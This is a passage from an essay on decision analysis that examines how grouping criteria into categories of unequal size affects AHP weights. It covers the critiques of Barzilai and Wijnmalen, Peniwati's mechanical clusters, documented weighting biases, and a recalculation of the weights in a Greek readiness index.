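Barzilai (1998), in *On the Decomposition of Value Functions*, used this dependence to argue against AHP altogether, showing that AHP can rank options differently in hierarchies that describe the same problem. Wijnmalen (2001), in *Improved Structural Weight Adjustment in Top Down Oriented Conventional AHP Hierarchies*, retells Barzilai's example. A company is choosing between two marketing strategies by their total annual revenue. Four executives each build a hierarchy of the company's five stores, differing only in how they group the stores into territories. A dollar is worth the same wherever the company earns it, so each executive gives equal weights to the territories and equal weights to the stores within each territory.

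In an invented example, strategy A would earn $6 million at store 1 and $2 million at each of the other four stores, for a total of $14 million. Strategy B would earn $3 million at every store, for a total of $15 million.

| Territories | Weight of each store | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Store 1; stores 2 and 3; stores 4 and 5 | 0.33 for store 1, 0.17 for the others | 3.33 | 3.00 |
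| Stores 1, 2 and 3; store 4; store 5 | 0.11 for stores 1 to 3, 0.33 for stores 4 and 5 | 2.44 | 3.00 |

Strategy B earns more, but strategy A ranks higher in the second row because the store where it does best is the only one in its territory. All the judgments are perfectly consistent, so the inconsistency ratio is zero in every row.

Barzilai (1999), in *On MAUT, AHP, and PFM*, blames the repeated rescaling of weights to sum to 1, and traces the procedure to a 1966 dissertation by J. R. Miller. The objection therefore covers any method that multiplies weights down a tree in this way. Like the decision analysts who insist on stated ranges, Barzilai holds that the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which depends on the units of the criteria. From this the paper concludes that nobody can validly set weights from the top of a hierarchy downward. (The same paper promotes Barzilai's own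 method, Preference Function Modelling.)

The example is weaker than this conclusion because the executives' weights contradict their stated view. If every store matters equally, a territory with two of the five stores has two fifths of the total importance, and an executive who gives it one third has made a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the question "How important is this territory?" doesn't mention the number of stores, and a person who believes that no territory is special will naturally answer that they are all equal.

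### Saaty's adjustment and Wijnmalen's corrections

Thomas Saaty's 1980 book already contained a remedy, the size adjustment:

adjusted category weight = (category weight × number of criteria) ÷ (the sum of these products over all categories)

In the second row of the table, the three territories have products of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Dividing each by their sum gives territory weights of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, so each store gets 1/5 and strategy B ranks first. The same happens in the third row. Expert Choice, a widely used AHP program, included the adjustment as an option, but Wijnmalen presumes that most people ignored it.

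Wijnmalen (1996), in *Expert Choice's "Structural Adjust" Needs to Be Adjusted*, found that the Structural Adjust option fails in deeper hierarchies because it accounts only for the next level down. Suppose a goal has two branches, one containing two categories of four criteria each and the other containing two criteria. With equal weights at every step, each criterion in the first branch gets 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.0625, while each criterion in the second gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The software makes no correction because each branch has two members on the next level.

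Wijnmalen's procedure counts all the criteria at the bottom of each branch, however many levels down they are. Here the two branches contain eight and two criteria, so their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and every criterion gets 0.1. The analyst repeats the count at each point where the hierarchy divides. The procedure leaves the options out of the count, whereas Expert Choice treated them like criteria. In a hierarchy with only one level of categories, like the Greek one, counting the criteria in each category is enough.

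After the adjustment, the average weight of the criteria in each category is proportional to the category's weight. Wijnmalen gives the example of a company that wants to grow in one territory and therefore values an extra dollar from there more than a dollar from elsewhere. The adjusted weights make the average store in that territory count more by the same ratio, however many stores the territory has.

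Wijnmalen also argues that Barzilai confused two kinds of hierarchy. In one, the analyst starts with the importance of the goal and divides it among the categories, then among their criteria. In the other, the analyst starts at the bottom, as with dollars earned in stores, and adds up the weights of a territory's stores to get the territory's weight. On this account, Barzilai's executives should have either used Saaty's adjustment or worked upward from the stores.

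### Whether a category is more than its contents

Peniwati defends AHP by arguing that a real category is not the sum of its parts. An organisation's capability, for example, is not the sum of its members' skills, because people can strengthen or weaken one another's work. If infrastructure influences a country's readiness in its own right, experts can judge the strength of that influence without counting criteria. The analyst then divides the category's weight among its criteria, so a longer list means smaller shares.

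Peniwati was answering a paper by Wedley, Schoner and Choo, not Barzilai. They had used AHP to estimate the distances from Singapore to 18 cities, which they grouped by direction into three sets of six. The weights matched the true distances until they removed Los Angeles, London and Melbourne without changing the weights for the directions. Dubai had correctly been weighted above Tokyo, at 0.048 to 0.044, but afterwards Tokyo was above Dubai, at 0.066 to 0.062.

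Peniwati explains that "northeast of Singapore" is not a criterion. It has no influence on how far away a city is, and its weight is only the combined distance of the cities in the group, so the weight has to change when a city leaves. In *Misuse of the Axiom of Independence in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Hauser and Peniwati call such a group a mechanical cluster. To recognise one, the analyst deletes the grouping and checks whether the remaining comparisons still make sense. People can compare the areas of shapes without first sorting them into squares, circles and triangles, so these groups are mechanical. But a manager who deletes leadership, computer skills and the other criteria for a promotion can no longer meaningfully compare the employees. Hauser and Peniwati say the analyst must derive a mechanical cluster's weight from its members instead of asking people to judge it.

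The Greek categories look more like mechanical clusters by this test. An expert can compare how much the number of patents and the quality of roads contribute to readiness without mentioning technology or infrastructure. The grouping mainly reduces the number of comparisons. Peniwati could plausibly reply that infrastructure has an effect beyond its separate parts because roads, mobile internet and roadside communication work together, but the weighted sum in the index has no term for such an effect.

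Peniwati's argument also offers little support for grouping criteria for convenience. Peniwati warns that if mechanical groups counted as criteria, simply changing the number of groups could change the relative importance of their members, and Barzilai would agree.

### Total importance or a typical criterion

The disagreement is about which question the experts thought they were answering. A category weight could represent the total importance of all the criteria in the category or the importance of a typical one. The total is the typical importance multiplied by the number of criteria, so the two readings require different calculations.

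Marttunen and colleagues give an example with seven equally important criteria, two in one category and five in the other. The correct aggregated weight for each criterion is 1/7, or about 0.14. The table extends their example to both readings and both methods.

| What the expert reports | Category weights | Each criterion's weight, plain multiplication | Each criterion's weight, size adjustment |
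|---|---|---|---|
| Total importance | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.07 and 0.17 |
| Importance of a typical criterion | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.10 | 0.14 and 0.14 |

Plain multiplication is right if the expert reported each category's total importance. The adjustment would then count the number of criteria twice and give criteria in the larger category too much weight. If the expert instead reported the typical importance of a category's criteria, the adjustment is right, because plain multiplication would leave out the number of criteria and give those in the larger category too little weight.

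The distances from Singapore show the same thing, and here the true values are known. Wedley, Schoner and Choo could weight each direction by either the total or the average distance of its cities, because with six cities in each group the results were identical. If Los Angeles were left out, totals and averages would give different results. Plain multiplication with averages would then put Vancouver about 1.6 times as far from Singapore as Vienna, when the true ratio is about 1.3. Totals would give the correct ratio. Peniwati wonders how a person would judge which group of cities is farther away, and whether they would do some averaging. When people judge importance instead of distance, there are no known values to check whether they used totals or averages.

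Wijnmalen's position is not entirely consistent. The 2001 paper treats the effect of category size as a distortion even when importance starts from the goal, but it is one only if the weights describe typical criteria. In 2004, Wedley and Wijnmalen wrote that the weight of a main criterion refers to the totality of the sub-criteria it covers. Under that definition, plain multiplication is correct, and each member of a larger category gets a smaller share because the total is divided among more sub-criteria.

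People who agree that a category weight is a total can still disagree about whether it should change when criteria are removed. On Peniwati's view, infrastructure keeps the same weight if an analyst drops three of its criteria. If the weight is only the sum of its criteria's weights, it should fall with each criterion removed. AHP's independence axiom fits Peniwati's view better, because under that axiom a category's importance cannot depend on the criteria below it.

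The Greek study does not report how the authors worded the comparison of categories. The usual AHP question, how important each category is to the goal, suggests that each weight is a total for the category. But Mylonas and colleagues describe their failure to account for category size as a simplification. Totals would need no adjustment for size, so at least when writing up the study, they seem to have thought that the number of criteria should count. The categories' similar sizes don't show whether they meant totals.

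### The Greek weights adjusted for size

All the results in this subsection are new calculations from the published tables. Multiplying each category's weight by its number of criteria gives 0.236 × 7 = 1.652 for policy, 0.408 × 6 = 2.448 for technology, 0.155 × 8 = 1.240 for infrastructure and 0.201 × 6 = 1.206 for consumer acceptance. These products sum to 6.546, and dividing each by that total gives the second row of the table.

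| Treatment | Policy | Technology | Infrastructure | Consumer acceptance | Greece's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.155 | 0.201 | 32.2% |
| Size adjustment, 27 weighted criteria | 0.252 | 0.374 | 0.189 | 0.184 | 33.5% |
| Size adjustment, 23 scored criteria | 0.242 | 0.419 | 0.133 | 0.206 | 31.7% |
| No size adjustment, weight of dropped criteria spread over all the others | 0.223 | 0.443 | 0.116 | 0.218 | 30.9% |

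The adjustment raises the weight of every infrastructure criterion by 22% and every policy criterion by 7%, and lowers the rest by 8%. Infrastructure overtakes consumer acceptance as the third most important category. Greece does best in infrastructure and worst in technology, so its index rises, but by little more than one percentage point.

The three most important criteria remain industry investment (0.112), the availability of the latest technology and capacity for innovation (0.076), and the number of non-governmental organisations (0.069). Just below them, the data-sharing environment now ranks above industry partnerships. Logistics infrastructure and the clarity of road markings remain at the bottom, but government-funded pilots replace the sharing of construction plans as the third least important criterion.

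The second row is still flawed because it counts eight criteria for infrastructure, although Greece has a score on only five of them. Using the numbers of scored criteria (6, 6, 5 and 6) reduces the weight of infrastructure to 0.133 and makes the index slightly lower than the published one. Whether the correction raises or lowers the index therefore depends on which criteria the analyst counts.

The last row treats category weights as totals that shrink when criteria are dropped. The three criteria that Mylonas and colleagues dropped held 31% of the infrastructure weight and 13% of the policy weight. Spreading this weight over all the remaining criteria, instead of keeping it within the two categories, lowers the index to 30.9%. How missing data are handled thus affects the index about as much here as the choice between plain multiplication and the size adjustment.

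None of these changes brings Greece near 37.5%, where its label would become "moderate". There is a general limit on how much the adjustment can do. If the largest category has *k* times as many criteria as the smallest, the share of total weight that moves between categories is at most

(√*k* − 1)/(√*k* + 1)

For the Greek sizes, *k* is 8/6 and the limit is 7%. Greece's category results range from 12% to 52%, so the adjustment could move its index by at most about three percentage points, whatever the category weights. Mylonas and colleagues are therefore right that the simplification has little effect on the overall result. It distorts comparisons between individual criteria more, because the ratio between a technology criterion and an infrastructure criterion changes by a quarter.

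Adjusting for size is not always the safest choice, because the number of criteria in a category is partly an editorial decision. Mylonas and colleagues merged parking facilities, power distribution and the density of charging stations into one criterion, the suitability of roadside structures. If they had kept the three separate, infrastructure would have had ten criteria. With the same published category weights, its adjusted weight would have been 0.226 instead of 0.189, even though conditions in Greece and the experts' priorities were the same. Someone who wanted infrastructure to count for more could list it in greater detail. Under plain multiplication, subdividing a criterion does not change the category's weight.

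### How the layout affects people's judgments

The effects described so far come from the arithmetic and would occur even if experts reported their priorities perfectly. The layout of a hierarchy can also influence the priorities they report. An analyst can correct the arithmetic after learning what the experts meant, but correcting the layout's influence requires estimating what they would have said under a different layout.

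Researchers have studied the splitting bias most. When an analyst divides a criterion in two and people weight all the criteria in one list, the two parts together tend to get more weight than the undivided criterion did. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five studies, and all of them found this bias, in some cases even when the researchers told participants to avoid it. Alam, Islam and Biswal (1994) found the same tendency with AHP. They asked people from various backgrounds to weight criteria for choosing a school, with and without more detailed subdivisions. The criteria described in more detail gained weight, and the researchers concluded that this bias can change the ranking of the options.

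Splitting doesn't always have this effect. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment in which splitting a criterion could either raise or lower its weight. The paper suggests that people's answers mainly reflect the order of the criteria, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another. For example, a person might give 2 points to the more important of two criteria and 1 point to the other, so the more important one gets 67% of the weight. If the analyst splits it and both halves still rank above the other criterion, the person gives 3, 2 and 1 points, and the halves together get 83%. If both halves now rank below the other criterion, they together get only 50%.

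In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) suggest a different mechanism, in which people start by dividing the weight equally at each branching point and then adjust it towards their real priorities, but not far enough. To test this, they asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic criteria for expanding the power system, once in a hierarchy and once in a single list. The results supported the hypothesis. They also built a model that estimates what the weights would have been without the bias.

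The example with seven equal criteria shows why anchoring and category size are easy to confuse. The correct category totals are 0.29 and 0.71, but a person who starts from 0.50 and 0.50 and moves only halfway will report 0.39 and 0.61. Plain multiplication then gives 0.20 to each criterion in the smaller category and 0.12 to each in the larger one. The size adjustment reverses the error, giving them 0.10 and 0.16. It corrects for a person who ignored the number of criteria completely, but this person partly accounted for it.

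Averaging can make stakeholders appear to anchor on equal weights when they did not. If one stakeholder gives two categories 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 each, though neither stakeholder weighted them anywhere near equally. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn that averages across large groups tend towards even weights and do not describe individual behaviour, and they consider it a mistake to infer an individual bias from such averages. The warning also applies to AHP panels, because similar group weights for two categories do not alone show whether the members anchored on equality or disagreed.

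### Unequal categories in practice

Marttunen and colleagues looked for such effects in 61 published hierarchies from environmental and energy decisions, 20 of which used AHP. Categories were usually unequal in size, and only five hierarchies were symmetrical. The largest branch had on average 3.1 times as many criteria as the smallest (median 2.5, maximum 10). The Greek ratio of 1.33 is well below this average, though ratios between 1 and 2 were the most common. At a ratio of 3.1, the size adjustment could move up to 28% of the total weight between categories, compared with 7% in the Greek case. The argument that categories are similar in size would therefore not hold for many of these studies.

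Marttunen and colleagues tested whether category size affected the weights in 23 asymmetrical cases that reported several sets of weights, 103 sets in all. For each set, they compared the average weight of a criterion in the smallest branch with the average in the largest. The smallest branch had the higher average in 71% of the sets, a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.001) that they call asymmetry bias. In 32% of the sets, the ratio of the average weights was within 30% of the ratio of the branch sizes, so the two branches had roughly equal total weights.

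A second comparison covered 65 sets of weights from 16 cases. In 20 sets, the criterion with the greatest weight was outside the branch with the greatest weight. In 17 of those 20 (85%), it was in the smallest branch. The paper's summary table applies the 85% to all 65 sets, but the correct figure for those is 42 of 65, or 65%. A criterion in a small branch can thus rank first overall because it shares the branch's weight with few others, which may partly explain the prominence of voluntariness in the Slovenian framework.

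Asymmetry bias and splitting bias can occur together, even though they seem to be opposites. If an analyst expands a category from two criteria to five, people may give the category somewhat more weight, but less than two and a half times as much, so each criterion in it gets less weight than before.

The pattern is well documented, but calling it a bias requires an assumption. Plain multiplication divides a category's weight among its criteria, so criteria in large categories have lower average weights unless the experts give those categories proportionally more weight. The lower weights would be a mistake if the extra criteria were additional concerns, each as important as those in other categories, but reasonable if they only described one concern in more detail. An engineer may list five measures of water quality and one of cost without believing that water quality matters five times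 as much. Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine people's true preferences in these cases, and they note that their results are consistent with weights having to add up to a fixed total.

The *p*-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the sign test treats the 103 sets as independent. They come from 23 cases, and people who weight the same hierarchy with the same analyst are likely to answer alike. Averaging may also account for some of the pattern. Across the whole collection, 12 cases reported individual weights, and 47 reported averages for groups or for all participants.

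Strong anchoring on equal weights seems unlikely, however. In 96 sets of weights for two to four main categories, the lowest category weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets came close to equality. People may still adjust too little from equal weights, as Jacobi and Hobbs describe, since weights can be far from equal and yet closer together than a person's real priorities. With AHP, the 1 to 9 scale may have the opposite effect, because it tends to produce more unequal weights than other methods. No one has established which effect was stronger for the Greek panel.

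Some analysts try to prevent splitting bias by hiding the criteria until people have weighted the categories. This removes the temptation to give more weight to categories with more criteria, but people can't judge the total importance of a category's criteria without knowing exactly what they are. Hiding the criteria therefore fits Peniwati's idea of a category as an influence in its own right much better than the idea of a category as the sum of its criteria.

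### When plain multiplication is acceptable

If every category has the same number of criteria, multiplying the weights gives the same result with or without an adjustment for category size. Analysts can sometimes arrange this, and Marttunen and colleagues recommend considering whether an asymmetrical hierarchy is appropriate. They also advise looking for ways to simplify any hierarchy with more than 15 criteria. But merging or splitting criteria only to equalise the numbers would be a poor solution if it made the criteria less meaningful.

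When categories contain different numbers of criteria, multiplying category weights by criterion weights without adjusting for size is acceptable if the experts knowingly judged each category as a whole. The analyst should show them the full list of criteria in each category and ask how much one entire list matters compared with another, as in swing weighting. The study should report the wording of the question so that readers can check that the arithmetic matches it. If the experts instead compared typical criteria from each category, the analyst has to adjust the weights for category size.

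The analyst also needs a rule for criteria that drop out later. If a category's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, the lost weight should go to all the remaining criteria, not only those in the same category. An analyst who keeps the category weights fixed, as Mylonas and colleagues did, has to argue that the category matters as much with fewer criteria. That argument is easier to defend for policy, which lost one of its seven criteria, than for infrastructure, which lost three of eight.

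When nobody recorded what the experts meant, plain multiplication is still good enough for conclusions that hold under both methods. In the Greek study, these include the "low" label and the three most important criteria, but not the claim that infrastructure is the least important category or the order of many criteria in the middle of the list.

A few comparisons across categories would provide better evidence. Under plain multiplication, consumer adoption of technology outweighs the readiness of technology infrastructure for change, 0.049 to 0.040. After the size adjustment, infrastructure readiness leads, 0.048 to 0.045. If the five authors said which criterion they consider more important, their answers would favour one method over the other.

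An analyst can also avoid asking experts to compare categories. Suppose the experts judge industry investment to be 3 times as important as the readiness of technology infrastructure. Industry investment has a local weight of 0.299 within technology, and readiness has a local weight of 0.255 within infrastructure, so the total weight of technology must be 3 × 0.255/0.299 = 2.6 times that of infrastructure. Three such judgments, together linking all four categories, are enough to set the category weights, and a few more would show whether the answers conflict. Wijnmalen recommends a related method, called linking-pin AHP, for hierarchies in which importance is built up from the bottom level. Because the experts compare only individual criteria, each category weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, and multiplying category weights by local weights is correct whatever the sizes of the categories.
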